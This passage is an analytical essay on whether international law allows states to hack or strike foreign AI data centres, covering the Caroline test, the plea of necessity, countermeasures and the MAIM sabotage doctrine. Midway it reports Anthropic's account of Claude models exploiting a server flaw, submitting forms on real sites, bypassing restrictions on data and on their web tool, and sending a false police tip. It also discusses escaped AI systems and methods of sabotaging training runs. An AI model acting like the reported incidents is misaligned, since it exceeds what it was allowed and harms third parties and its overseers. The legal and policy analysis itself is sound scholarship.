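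No inspection today would be so accurate. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team studied internal performance data, computing and staffing records and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. But the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other developers.

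The company in that case had let the inspectors in, yet the inspection took more than two months and left wide uncertainty about a speed, which is easier to measure than a danger. A host that opposed an inspection could cause much more difficulty. It could agree to one and then argue for weeks about who the inspectors should be. The host would lose nothing by this, while each month of argument would reduce the neighbour's chance of a successful strike by seven percentage points. The neighbour could fairly complain, though it would also find a deliberate delay easier to prove to other governments than a forecast.

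Even if every alternative has failed, Webster's requirement that there be "no moment for deliberation" remains a problem. A neighbour that strikes in month 4, after studying the project since the beginning, has planned the operation. Lawyers such as O'Meara, who treat the whole formula as a test of necessity, can accept this, but anyone who takes the phrase literally cannot, unless they accept something like Ashburton's argument about the few minutes on the river.

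### Proof that arrives too late

A state that waits for the required proof will be right about the threat but unable to stop it with a strike. In the example, the neighbour first has better than even odds of being right in month 12, when a strike almost always fails. Lubell's standard, which requires a specific attack that is reasonably certain, is stricter still. If "reasonably certain" means 90 percent, the neighbour reaches it in month 22, nine months after the chance of a successful strike fell to zero.

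One answer is to require less proof when the possible harm is greater. Quarantine officials act on suspicion when a disease is bad enough, and people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. If a catastrophe would kill a million people and a strike would kill 50, a 25 percent chance of the catastrophe seems more than enough to justify the strike.

The calculation leaves out most of a strike's effects. The host may lawfully strike back, and if it has nuclear weapons, the result may be the catastrophe that the neighbour feared. A 25 percent rule would also apply to every state, and a government that wanted a pretext could easily put the danger from a rival's laboratory at 25 percent.

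The example exaggerates the problem if evidence comes quickly or targets stay vulnerable. If the chance of a successful strike fell by three points a month instead of seven, a strike in month 12 would still work 54 percent of the time, and the neighbour could wait until the odds favoured a strike. This might be true of a project that depends on one very large data centre and guards its weights too well for copies to spread. The numbers for real projects depend partly on how much outsiders can see, and there is some evidence about that from 2026.

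### How much anyone could see in 2026

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, a skill that affects how fast AI research can speed up. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks and had 20 models, released between 2023 and 2026, direct experiments on them. The same coding agent carried out the experiments for every model, so the models differed only in judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and used the best human attempt on each task for comparison. A model that reached the expert's score with half the computing time counted as twice as efficient.

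The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Among the leading models, efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. If that pace held, models would become about 60 percent more efficient during a two-month inspection and about five times as efficient between month 5 and month 12 of the example. But the interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, so the increase between those months could be anywhere from under threefold to about 17-fold.

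When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the final scores from the same tests, ignoring computing time, they found no acceleration, with a doubling about every 14.6 months throughout. A government that tracked efficiency would have seen a sharp change at the end of 2025, while one that tracked final scores would have seen steady growth, and both would have read their data correctly. A state that wanted to strike could cite the efficiency figures, and the host could answer with the final scores.

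TasteVal also covered only publicly available models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, from the public models alone, one could still argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument untenable. METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. So outsiders could see only the less alarming part of the build-up, and well-informed people underestimated the rest.

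Other governments still cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to keep it from other developers. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model on tasks with checkable answers, but the public did not see its observations, which dated from 23 September, until 9 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

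Misbehaviour might be easier to notice than capability, since it leaves traces on other people's computers. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around restrictions on data and on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic described the impact as minimal and briefed the White House and the agencies.

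In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up as spam. In October, Fortune reported that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Even a police department with the evidence in its own inbox did not know that an AI system was responsible until the developer told it. In the example, a two-month delay would have used up the whole period between a useful request for an inspection and the last useful strike.

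Developers also test directly for dangerous capabilities, where the main worry is a sudden jump. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model past the lower threshold, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model past CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had passed only CB-1, and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either.

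Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the judgement about Mythos 5.2 in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and quotes some of the results behind it. Teams used the model for demanding scientific work, and graders estimated that reproducing their submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overrated how original its ideas were.

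Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He expects somebody will one day find a way around the models' weaknesses and produce a sudden change, and he is not convinced this kind of testing will detect it in advance. Anthropic's August risk report lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger and use more computing power.

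A sudden jump in capability would suit the Caroline test better than slow growth, because the danger would begin at an identifiable time. But that would not help the neighbour much if nobody could predict the jump. The chance of catastrophe might stay near 5 percent for months and then rise to 60 percent in a week, long after the company had spread its weights over several countries.

### Decisions nobody has made yet

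The 25 percent in month 5 is partly a forecast of what people will do. The company has to finish the model, and then somebody has to deploy it carelessly or use it to attack. Any of them might decide otherwise. An attack that depends on several more decisions is not yet on its way, and the neighbour might still be able to influence each of those decisions without using force.

Suppose the 25 percent is the product of a 50 percent chance that the company finishes the project and a 50 percent chance that a finished system does the harm. A strike in month 5, which works 55 percent of the time, would cut the danger to about 11 percent. A diplomatic effort that halved the company's chance of finishing would cut it to 12.5 percent. The reductions are nearly equal, but the diplomatic effort kills nobody and leaves a strike available if the talks fail quickly enough.

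However, any claim of self-defence against an attack that has not begun depends on predicting somebody's choices. The Japanese fleet could have turned back before Pearl Harbor. If the law let a state act only when nobody could change their mind, the state would have to wait until the missile had been launched. Competition may also make a decision nearly certain, even if those making it are free in principle to choose otherwise. A company that believes its rival is two months behind will probably not stop at a foreign ambassador's request.

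The reply is stronger when the danger is loss of control. Once a system has escaped and nobody can switch it off, the only human decisions left to influence are those of the people who run the servers it uses. But before the escape, the developer makes the decisions, and developers have sometimes stopped. OpenAI paused some of its own work in 2026 over dangers it could not rule out, without being threatened with force. A strike may instead convince the host's government that it needs the system after all and should build the next one underground, much as Iraq responded to the loss of Osirak by enriching uranium in secret.

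Probability alone does not determine whether an attack is imminent. A 25 percent chance of an earthquake and a 25 percent chance that a company will act recklessly call for different responses, because the company can change its behavior if warned.

### Why small attacks add up and small improvements do not

International lawyers have a doctrine for dangers that build up through minor attacks, called "accumulation of events". The International Court of Justice left open in *Nicaragua* whether such attacks could be added together. The question came up again in *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, where Uganda complained of repeated attacks by rebels based in the Congo. The court answered that even if the attacks were cumulative, they were not attributable to the Congolese state.

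The doctrine lets a victim state add up the damage from separate raids, so 20 raids that each kill one person can weigh as much as one raid that kills 20. It also lets the state cite the pattern as evidence that another raid is coming, whereas responding to a single raid after the raiders have gone home looks like revenge. Roberto Ago, an Italian jurist who studied self-defence for the UN's International Law Commission, wrote in 1980 that a state facing a succession of attacks could answer with one larger action to end them. Israel relied on similar reasoning for decades to defend large responses to small cross-border raids, but the Security Council condemned many of those responses.

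The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the idea to cyber operations on three conditions. The same attacker, or attackers acting together, must be responsible for all the operations, the operations must be related, and their combined scale and effects must be grave enough to amount to an armed attack.

Suppose a rival's AI system cuts off the electricity to a different town every week for six months, and a few patients die each time. The victim state can add up the deaths, and the weekly pattern is good evidence of another attack next week. The system's growing capability also matters, because it suggests that the next blackout will be larger.

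The accumulation of events doctrine lets a state add up the damage from a series of small attacks, each of which is already unlawful. If an AI system spends six months getting better at blacking out a simulated grid on the company's own computers, there is no damage to add up, and each improvement is lawful.

Real incidents involving AI systems do not add up to much yet either. Anthropic's four cases of unauthorised access, the later form submissions and the false police tip did little harm in total, their targets were unconnected, and no state directed any of them. If incidents like these became frequent and deadly, and a government knowingly let them continue, the victims could begin to make a case from them. That case would rest on the harm the systems had already done, much as Britain's case over the *Caroline* rested partly on the cannon fire from Navy Island.

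### Whether better forecasts would rescue early strikes

If the main trouble is that proof comes too late, better forecasting might solve it. Grimal and Pollard, two international lawyers at the University of Buckingham, argued in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022) that it would. In their argument, AI is the forecaster, not the threat. They imagine robots with advanced AI that can foresee other states' moves far better than people can, and they would let such a machine lawfully authorise force against a grave threat that is latent but not yet imminent.

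Grimal and Pollard begin with a case that the present law handles badly. An island state called Europa has a long-standing enemy, Hegemone, which has built up its armed forces for 15 years and says the world would be better off without Europa. Europa suffers a growing number of cyberattacks, none serious enough to be an armed attack, and Hegemone's troops gather on a nearby island. They conclude that Europa may not use force. It doesn't know exactly what attack is coming, it has time to deliberate and it has a choice of means, so it fails the Caroline test. They worry that by the time Europa passes the test there may be nothing left to defend.

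Grimal and Pollard would change the date at which a state must show necessity. At present, a state that acted in 2021 against an attack it expected in 2029 would have to show that force was a last resort in 2021, which is almost impossible eight years before the attack. They would let a machine that had calculated every move and countermove apply the requirement as things would stand in 2029. They compare it to a chess program that calculates during the opening that the endgame is lost.

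The machine would have to complete three stages before anyone could act:

- It would verify the threat. There must be a threat that breaches Article 2(4) of the Charter, it must present a clear and present danger, and the future attack must be grave enough.
- It would establish that force would be a last resort at that future point.
- It would check the target. Only military objectives would qualify, civilian harm could not be excessive, and the machine would also have to consider the aftermath, including whether people could rebuild.

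Accurate forecasts would help a great deal. In the example, a machine that could identify the five dangerous projects in month 0, when a strike works 90 percent of the time, would let the neighbour strike them and spare the other 95. But when few projects are dangerous, the forecasts must be extremely accurate. A machine that correctly classified nine in ten dangerous projects and nine in ten harmless ones would flag 4.5 dangerous projects and 9.5 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless. For nine in ten of its targets to be dangerous, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless project in 190.

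Grimal and Pollard accept that, with today's technology, it is "an utterly defensible position" to doubt that a machine could ever predict every outcome. They expect people to come to trust the forecasts as the record improves. AI forecasting has improved since 2022, but forecasts about AI itself can still change sharply when one input changes. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a published tool for predicting AI progress, the probability of a runaway acceleration driven by research judgement alone rose from 51 to 88 percent, and the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called the substitution naive. Still, a forecast that changes this much with one new number is less reliable than a chess program's assessment of an endgame.

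Even perfect prediction would not obviously make force necessary. A machine that could predict in 2021 that an attack would come in 2029 should also be able to predict which treaty, bribe, sanction or warning would prevent it, and the state would have eight years to try them. Better foresight gives a state more alternatives to force. In Grimal and Pollard's own scenario, Europa can appeal to Hegemone's citizens, or remind the government of the nearby island of their old friendship and the danger of hosting foreign troops. Grimal and Pollard would answer that the machine might find that all such measures fail and that events have reached a point of no return. Their proposal would then be close to the last window of opportunity test, with a computer replacing the intelligence service, and it would be just as hard to prove what the other side intends.

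The outside investigation that the Nuremberg Tribunal required would also be difficult. Grimal and Pollard think people may come to rely on predictions without knowing how the machine reached them. A government could show the Security Council the machine's past successes but not the reasons for this prediction, and after a successful strike nobody could learn whether the attack would have come. Its enemies would have machines too, and if Hegemone's machine predicted that Europa's was about to recommend a strike, it might recommend striking first.

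The proposal also would not cover the neighbour's case. The machine must first find a threat that breaches the Charter, and a private company training a model has threatened nobody. It must then confirm that the target is a military objective, which a commercial data centre usually is not. So even Grimal and Pollard, who would allow more than almost any other lawyers writing on this subject, would not let the neighbour bomb the data centre over what the finished model might do.

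## The plea of necessity and a danger that is distant but certain

A state that relies on self-defence has to point to an attack, and the company in the example has attacked nobody. The plea of necessity has no such requirement. It belongs to the law of state responsibility, which governs what follows when a state breaks an international obligation. Necessity excuses the breach if it was the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. The peril may come from a storm, a disease or a machine, and the state whose rights give way may have done nothing wrong.

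In March 1967 the Liberian oil tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters, and its oil threatened the English coast. When other remedies failed, the British government bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Nobody had attacked Britain. The government gave no legal justification, though it stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. No other government protested. Lawyers now often cite the episode as an example of necessity.

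### What a state has to prove

The usual statement of the plea is Article 25 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a group of lawyers who draft statements of international law for the United Nations. Its articles are not a treaty, though courts often apply them as if they were. Under Article 25, a state may not plead necessity unless its act:

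- was the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril; and
- did not seriously impair an essential interest of the state to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.

Even then, the plea fails if the obligation rules out necessity or if the state contributed to the situation. The Commission worded the rule in the negative because governments had abused the plea. Its main example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Belgium and Luxembourg in 1914, which the German chancellor defended by telling parliament that necessity knows no law.

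A successful plea does not cancel the obligation. The state must comply again once the peril has passed, and it may have to pay for the damage it caused in the meantime.

Article 25's status as existing law is less certain than its wording suggests. Sloane, in *On the Use and Abuse of Necessity* (2012), points out that the International Court of Justice cited only the Commission's draft when it called the plea customary law in 1997. The Commission then cited the court. Manton, in *Necessity in International Law* (2016), accepts that this reasoning was circular but replies that many states have since relied on the plea or implicitly accepted it, and that every tribunal where they argued it has treated it as law. That seems enough to make the plea available, though it does not settle how strictly courts should apply it.

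### The *Caroline* as a case of necessity

The International Law Commission lists the *Caroline* among its precedents. In its view the incident, though usually called self-defence, "really involved the plea of necessity", and it happened when the law on force had a quite different basis. The Commission notes that Henry Fox spoke of "self-defence and self-preservation", and that the British government's legal advisers defended the raid as a "measure of precaution". Ashburton said that respect for territory could give way only for the shortest possible period, while the necessity lasted.

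This reading has much in its favour. The United States had not attacked Canada. Drew's men burned a private boat that was supplying private rebels, on the territory of a government that had failed to stop them, which is a closer parallel to a company's data centre than an enemy missile would be. But Webster asked Britain to show a necessity "of self-defence", and in 1841 neither side had much reason to separate necessity from self-defence.

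Whether the Caroline raid counts as self-defence or necessity matters more today. If it was self-defence, Webster's formula is still a guide to when a state may strike first. If it was necessity, the raid is a poor precedent for any strike, because most lawyers think necessity no longer excuses force.

### Hungary and the Danube dams

The leading case on a slow danger arose from a 1977 agreement between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube to produce electricity, improve navigation and prevent floods. The power station at Gabčíkovo, on the Czechoslovak side, was to release water twice a day, when demand for electricity was highest. This required a reservoir of 60 square kilometres at Dunakiliti and another dam downstream at Nagymaros, in Hungary, to even out the surges.

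Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and abandoned the dam in October. In the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), it pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". It predicted harms that would mostly have taken years to develop: groundwater near the reservoir would fall and deteriorate, the old river would silt up with sand, and erosion below Nagymaros would reduce the yield of the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

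The court readily agreed that the environment was an essential interest, but whether there was a peril was a harder question. Hungary had repeatedly said in 1989 that the effects were uncertain and had asked for more studies. The court answered that uncertainty, however serious, could not establish a peril. Imminence meant "immediacy" or "proximity" and went "far beyond the concept of 'possibility'". But a long-term peril might count as imminent once the evidence showed that its realisation, "however far off it might be", was still certain and inevitable.

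Hungary could not show that. The dangers at Nagymaros depended on the power station's operating rules, which the two governments had not settled. At Gabčíkovo, the feared damage would come from slow natural processes that were hard to assess. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after the works were complete. The court treated the report as a sign that nobody had established the peril. By that reasoning, Hungary could have proved the peril only by finishing the project and running it until 1994 or later. A government that must wait until month 12 to be sure about an AI model faces much the same problem.

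Hungary also had other options. It could have added gravel to the river to replace the eroded bed, or treated river water for Budapest to drink, and the court did not think the higher cost of treatment mattered. The Dunakiliti dam stood on Hungarian soil, so Hungary could have controlled some of the river's flow. The treaty also let it take extra water in return for a smaller share of the electricity. Talks that might have changed the project were still going on.

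Finally, Hungary had helped bring about the situation. It had signed the treaty after many scientific studies. In 1983 it asked to slow the work, mainly for economic reasons, and in 1989 it asked to speed the work up, then suspended it three months later. The court did not decide which side's scientists were right, but it held that this history would have defeated the plea even if there had been a real necessity.

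### Certainty in place of closeness

Manton argues that the court in effect replaced the requirement of imminence with a test of likelihood. A peril cannot be both close and far off, so calling a distant peril "imminent" only hides the change. He thinks closeness still matters as evidence, since a nearer danger is easier to prove and leaves fewer alternatives. O'Meara says much the same about self-defence. The plea of necessity is therefore less strict about timing than Lubell's reading of self-defence, which rules out force against a distant attack even if it is certain.

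Hardly any forecast could meet a requirement of certainty. James Crawford, one of Hungary's lawyers in the case, later guided the Commission's articles to completion. He pointed out that a peril by definition has not happened yet, so a state cannot prove that it was certain to happen. In his view, some scientific uncertainty should not defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time, such as a proper risk assessment, establishes the peril. The Commission adopted this view in its commentary but required that the evidence "clearly" establish the peril, a word that Manton finds hard to reconcile with scientific uncertainty.

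Crawford also recorded a looser wording, which would have covered any peril that "could not reasonably be excluded" on the best information available. OpenAI gave almost the same reason for slowing its work on Astra. The Commission did not adopt this wording, so the kind of doubt that led OpenAI to pause its own training would not excuse a state for breaking its obligations to another state.

### The conditions applied to a training run

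Suppose that in month 5 the neighbour hacks into the host's networks and cuts the company's data centre off from the internet for a month, so that nobody can copy the model or use it abroad. Suppose also that the hack breaches the host's sovereignty, though it damages nothing and is not a use of force. The neighbour pleads necessity.

The state could easily show an essential interest, because the Commission counts the functioning of a state's essential services and the safety of its people. A blackout across several cities would also be grave enough. But the hypothetical chance of catastrophe in month 5 is 25 percent, which makes it unlikely and far from certain and inevitable.

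Druzin, Boute and Ramsden want governments to act against the risk that AI will cause human extinction, but they concede in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) that scientists have reached no consensus on its probability, and that most of the experts who warn of the danger do not call it highly probable. Disagreement among experts does not by itself defeat a plea of necessity. The International Law Commission expects informed people to differ about such things as the safety of large structures, and Manton thinks the scientific opinion behind a plea need not be unanimous. But he insists on positive evidence of a peril, and much of Hungary's evidence showed only that the consequences were unknown.

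The neighbour would have a stronger case than Hungary on this point, because test results showing that the model can break into grid computers are positive evidence of what it can do. Its case would be weaker on another point, because the results are weak evidence of whether anyone will let the model do so, whereas a river starts to erode its bed without anybody deciding that it should. The plea therefore fits loss of control best. If a system had escaped and was spreading through servers that nobody could clear, the first blackout might be weeks away and still be about as certain as anything a court could expect a government to prove.

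The neighbour would also have to show that its hack was the only way to protect itself, and Crawford summarised the rule by saying that "only" means "only". Israel failed this test in 2004, when the International Court of Justice was not convinced that the route of its wall in the West Bank was the only way to protect itself. The neighbour could disconnect the computers that control its grid from the internet, repair the flaws the model exploits and train staff to run the system by hand. This might cost billions, but the law expects a state to try even costly alternatives. Cooperation, including through international organisations, also counts as an alternative. The objection is weaker against dangers that a country cannot shut out, such as a disease designed with a model's help.

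The plea also depends on the harm to the host. A month offline would cost the company money, but that probably would not seriously harm an essential interest of the host state. If the same data centre held hospital records or ran the tax system, the plea could fail. The host might also argue that leadership in AI is essential to its security. The neighbour cannot simply put its own interests first, because the Commission asks for a reasonable assessment of the interests on both sides.

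The rule about contribution would be a problem for the states most able to carry out such a hack, because many of them have AI industries. If the neighbour had subsidised its own laboratories, refused to discuss a joint slowdown and sold the company its chips, it would look rather like Hungary, which asked for faster work and then stopped it. The Commission requires the contribution to be substantial, so the neighbour could argue that the company would have trained the model anyway. That would be hard to prove if the company had been telling its investors for years that it had to keep ahead of the neighbour's laboratories. A small country with no AI industry would have contributed less to the danger, but might not have hackers able to carry out the operation.

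A host government might also need the plea. If foreign investors own the data centre, an order to stop the run could breach an investment treaty. According to Sloane, almost all the recent investment cases on necessity arose from Argentina's financial crisis at the turn of the century, and tribunals disagreed about whether Argentina could rely on the plea. A host that had attracted the company with cheap land and electricity would have to show that it had not contributed to the peril. Still, it would be acting on its own territory, with its own officials and access to the evidence, so this may be the most realistic use of the plea against AI.

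### Why the plea does not excuse a strike

Under Article 26, necessity cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not depart from it even by agreement. The International Law Commission's list of these norms includes the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture. Most lawyers would add the whole ban on force in Article 2(4) of the Charter. If they are right, necessity cannot excuse a missile strike on the data centre, however certain the peril.

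Manton explains why states should not be able to plead necessity as an excuse for force. States accept three grounds for using force on another's territory: a decision of the Security Council, self-defence and consent. A state that could plead necessity would need no Council vote, armed attack or permission, so the plea would make all three grounds largely pointless. Manton argues that the ban on force can be absolute and still have these exceptions, because they define what the ban covers. A state that lawfully defends itself therefore never departs from it. When the subject came up in a General Assembly committee in 1980, several governments rejected necessity as an excuse for force and none defended it. Belgium did plead it after NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, but the case ended without a ruling on the point.

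*The Law of State Responsibility in Relation to Border Crossings* (Arimatsu, 2013) argues the opposite for cases where some governments invoke the "unable or unwilling" doctrine. To claim self-defence against an armed group abroad, these governments often have to stretch the evidence that the host state was involved. Arimatsu thinks pleading necessity would be more honest, because they would not have to accuse the host state of anything. When Turkey pursued Kurdish fighters into northern Iraq in 1995, it did not cite Article 51. It said that Iraq could not control the area and that Turkey respected Iraq's sovereignty.

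Arimatsu avoids the bar in Article 26 by arguing that the ban on aggression is peremptory but that not every use of force is aggression. In 1980 the Commission left open whether necessity might cover limited incursions, including one to neutralise "a source of troubles" that threatened to spread across a border. An AI system out of control on a neighbour's servers would fit that description well. It would also fit Arimatsu's definition of a non-state actor, "any entity with the capacity to launch an armed attack", though her examples are armed groups, terrorists and rebels.

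Arimatsu's argument is more useful as a proposal than as a statement of the law. She accepts that most lawyers disagree, that states have seldom pleaded necessity for force, and that it is doubtful whether the plea survived the Charter in this form. The Commission also wrote in its 2001 commentary that Article 25 is not meant to settle when states may use force. Even if Arimatsu is right, she is writing about states that have already been attacked and fear more attacks, and she doubts that a pattern of attacks would make the threat grave enough. Her argument might help a government that wanted to disable servers hosting an escaped and lethal system, but it would not help the neighbour of a company in month 5 of training.

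### What the neighbour may still do without force

The neighbour needs no excuse for acts that are unfriendly but lawful, which lawyers call retorsion. It can end aid to the host, block the company's traffic at its own border, or refuse to sell the company chips if no trade agreement forbids that.

Necessity could extend the list to measures that temporarily break an obligation, such as suspending part of a trade agreement or cutting off the data centre. One old model is Russia's 1893 ban on seal hunting in an area of the high seas, which it imposed because hunters were about to exterminate the herd. Russia called the ban provisional and precautionary, and offered to negotiate a longer settlement with Britain.

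Deleting the model's weights would be much harder to excuse, because necessity covers only what the peril strictly requires. If isolating the model is enough, necessity does not cover deletion. Destroying the only copy would probably also leave the neighbour owing compensation. Hungary accepted that it would have owed compensation even if its plea had succeeded.

Seizing the chips at sea would be legally risky too. Canada seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas in 1995, saying it had to stop overfishing of a threatened stock. Spain called the arrest unlawful, but the International Court of Justice found it had no jurisdiction, and the settlement left both sides' legal positions unchanged.

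### The host's duty to prevent harm

The neighbour has a different legal route if the host has broken an obligation. Besides the *Corfu Channel* duty over the use of its territory, a state must ensure that activities under its control respect the environment of others, a rule the International Court of Justice repeated in the Danube case. The host must take reasonable care, which includes supervising private companies, but it does not have to guarantee that no harm occurs. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the court said that a state could be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of companies in its jurisdiction.

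In 2001 the Commission also completed a set of articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. They cover a low probability of disastrous harm as well as a high probability of significant harm. The state where the activity takes place should require prior authorisation, assess the risk and notify the states likely to be affected. A 5 percent chance of blacking out several cities could easily fall within the articles. The law might therefore require the host state to act in month 0 on a risk that would not let its neighbour plead necessity in month 12.

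However, these articles are not a treaty either, and they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". Smoke and floodwater that cross a border meet this condition. It is less clear that a model sending commands to a foreign substation does, even if it causes a blackout, and the general duty in *Corfu Channel* may suit that case better.

Druzin and colleagues argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI's extinction risk. They rely on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They treat it as a general principle of international law and combine it with the right to life, which obliges governments to protect people as well as not to kill them. If they are right, scientific disagreement about the risk would not excuse a government that did nothing.

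The argument is strongest on irreversibility, since nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. It is weaker on what governments must do. Manton finds the precautionary principle's legal status unclear, and he cites environmental lawyers who observe that under it states should not use uncertainty as an excuse, but that it does not specify which measures they should take. California could say that SB 53 is already a precaution. A government's duty to protect the right to life also applies mainly to people within its jurisdiction, and lawyers dispute how far it extends across borders.

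In September, Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the State Department, and Beatrice Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* (2026) that AI companies' own warnings demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate the technology. Clearer rules would help the neighbour a good deal, because it is hard to prove that a government has broken a duty when nobody has agreed what the duty requires.

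### Countermeasures if the host fails in that duty

If the host has broken an obligation to the neighbour, the neighbour may respond with countermeasures that do not involve force. The peril need not be imminent, and the neighbour need not show that its response was the only one available. It could suspend a trade concession, freeze the host government's assets or isolate the data centre, provided the measure is proportionate to the injury. It must ask the host to comply and offer to negotiate.

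It is hard to show a breach before any harm has occurred. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state breaks an obligation to prevent an event only when the event happens. It can break a duty to assess a risk or warn a neighbour earlier. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to follow the required procedure before letting companies build mills on a river it shares with Argentina, though the evidence did not show that the mills had caused unlawful pollution. By analogy, the neighbour would have a better case if it argued that the host had refused to assess the model or share what it knew than if it argued only that the model was dangerous.

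A state takes countermeasures at its own risk. If a court later finds that the host had broken no obligation, the neighbour is the wrongdoer, even if it acted in good faith. Countermeasures may incidentally harm private companies, but they cannot excuse a breach of duties to a third country, so the neighbour could not use them to justify hacking rented servers there.

Countermeasures must also aim to change the host's conduct. The neighbour may cut off the data centre to make the government assess the model, but not to shut the model down permanently. Once the host has done what the law requires and repaired any injury, the neighbour must restore the connection, even if the company is still training the model.

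## Sabotage and strikes on AI data centres

International law forbids countermeasures that involve force, but a government that thinks a foreign AI project threatens its survival may go beyond what the law allows. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that rival states will disable any project that comes close to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. They call this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name that recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack.

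### Why rivals would sabotage each other

A rival that built a superintelligence might use it to overpower every other country, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Either outcome threatens other states, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to act before the project succeeds. The researchers also think sabotage is fairly easy, because a frontier training run needs a huge building full of chips, which satellites can see and missiles can hit. Burying the building would take several extra years and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still get at it. If every government understands this, they argue, none will risk rushing to build superintelligence.

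The paper describes a ladder of increasingly severe actions:

- Spies read the developers' messages and learn what to target.
- Insiders or hackers secretly spoil a training run by tampering with the data or the weights, or by making chips fail more often.
- Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, or delete its code.
- Missiles hit the data centre or its power plant.
- The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

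Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary, and they urge governments to improve their cyberattacks so that they never need missiles. They also want governments to place large AI data centres far from cities and to spare those that only serve consumers.

The paper puts a "kinetic threshold" between hacking and missiles, but the legal threshold for the use of force is lower, because a hack that burns out the chips very probably counts as force too. A government that followed the paper's escalation ladder could use force against another state while believing it had not yet done so.

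### Red lines, visibility and escalation

Wildeford and his co-author, Oscar Delaney, doubt that AI sabotage can deter rivals as nuclear weapons do. A nuclear launch is unmistakable and its target can see it coming, but gradual progress in AI offers no such signal. Rivals may also misjudge how dangerous a project is, especially if training is spread across many sites or done underground. An attack may fail because the developer can rebuild or move the work, and it may also start a war. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might fear the response to sabotage more than American dominance.

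In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), written at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney later expressed the theory as a series of probabilities. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI development by at least six months and, if it did, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

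On the same figures, the chance that China acts and the United States does not back down is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17 percent. These are one researcher's guesses, but 17 percent is a high chance of a clash between nuclear powers under a theory whose main attraction is stability.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that the theory does have a red line, an "intelligence recursion" in which AI systems carry out AI research with no people involved. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond, but Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. They add that a vague line can still deter. For example, nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on American infrastructure would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, but rivals seem unwilling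 to test the limit. Small acts of sabotage can also show a rival where the line is before anyone escalates.

They also argue that poor visibility and the risk of escalation come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. This is largely true. But MAIM works only if sabotage does, so it depends on governments not protecting their AI projects too well, and weak security helps thieves as well as saboteurs.

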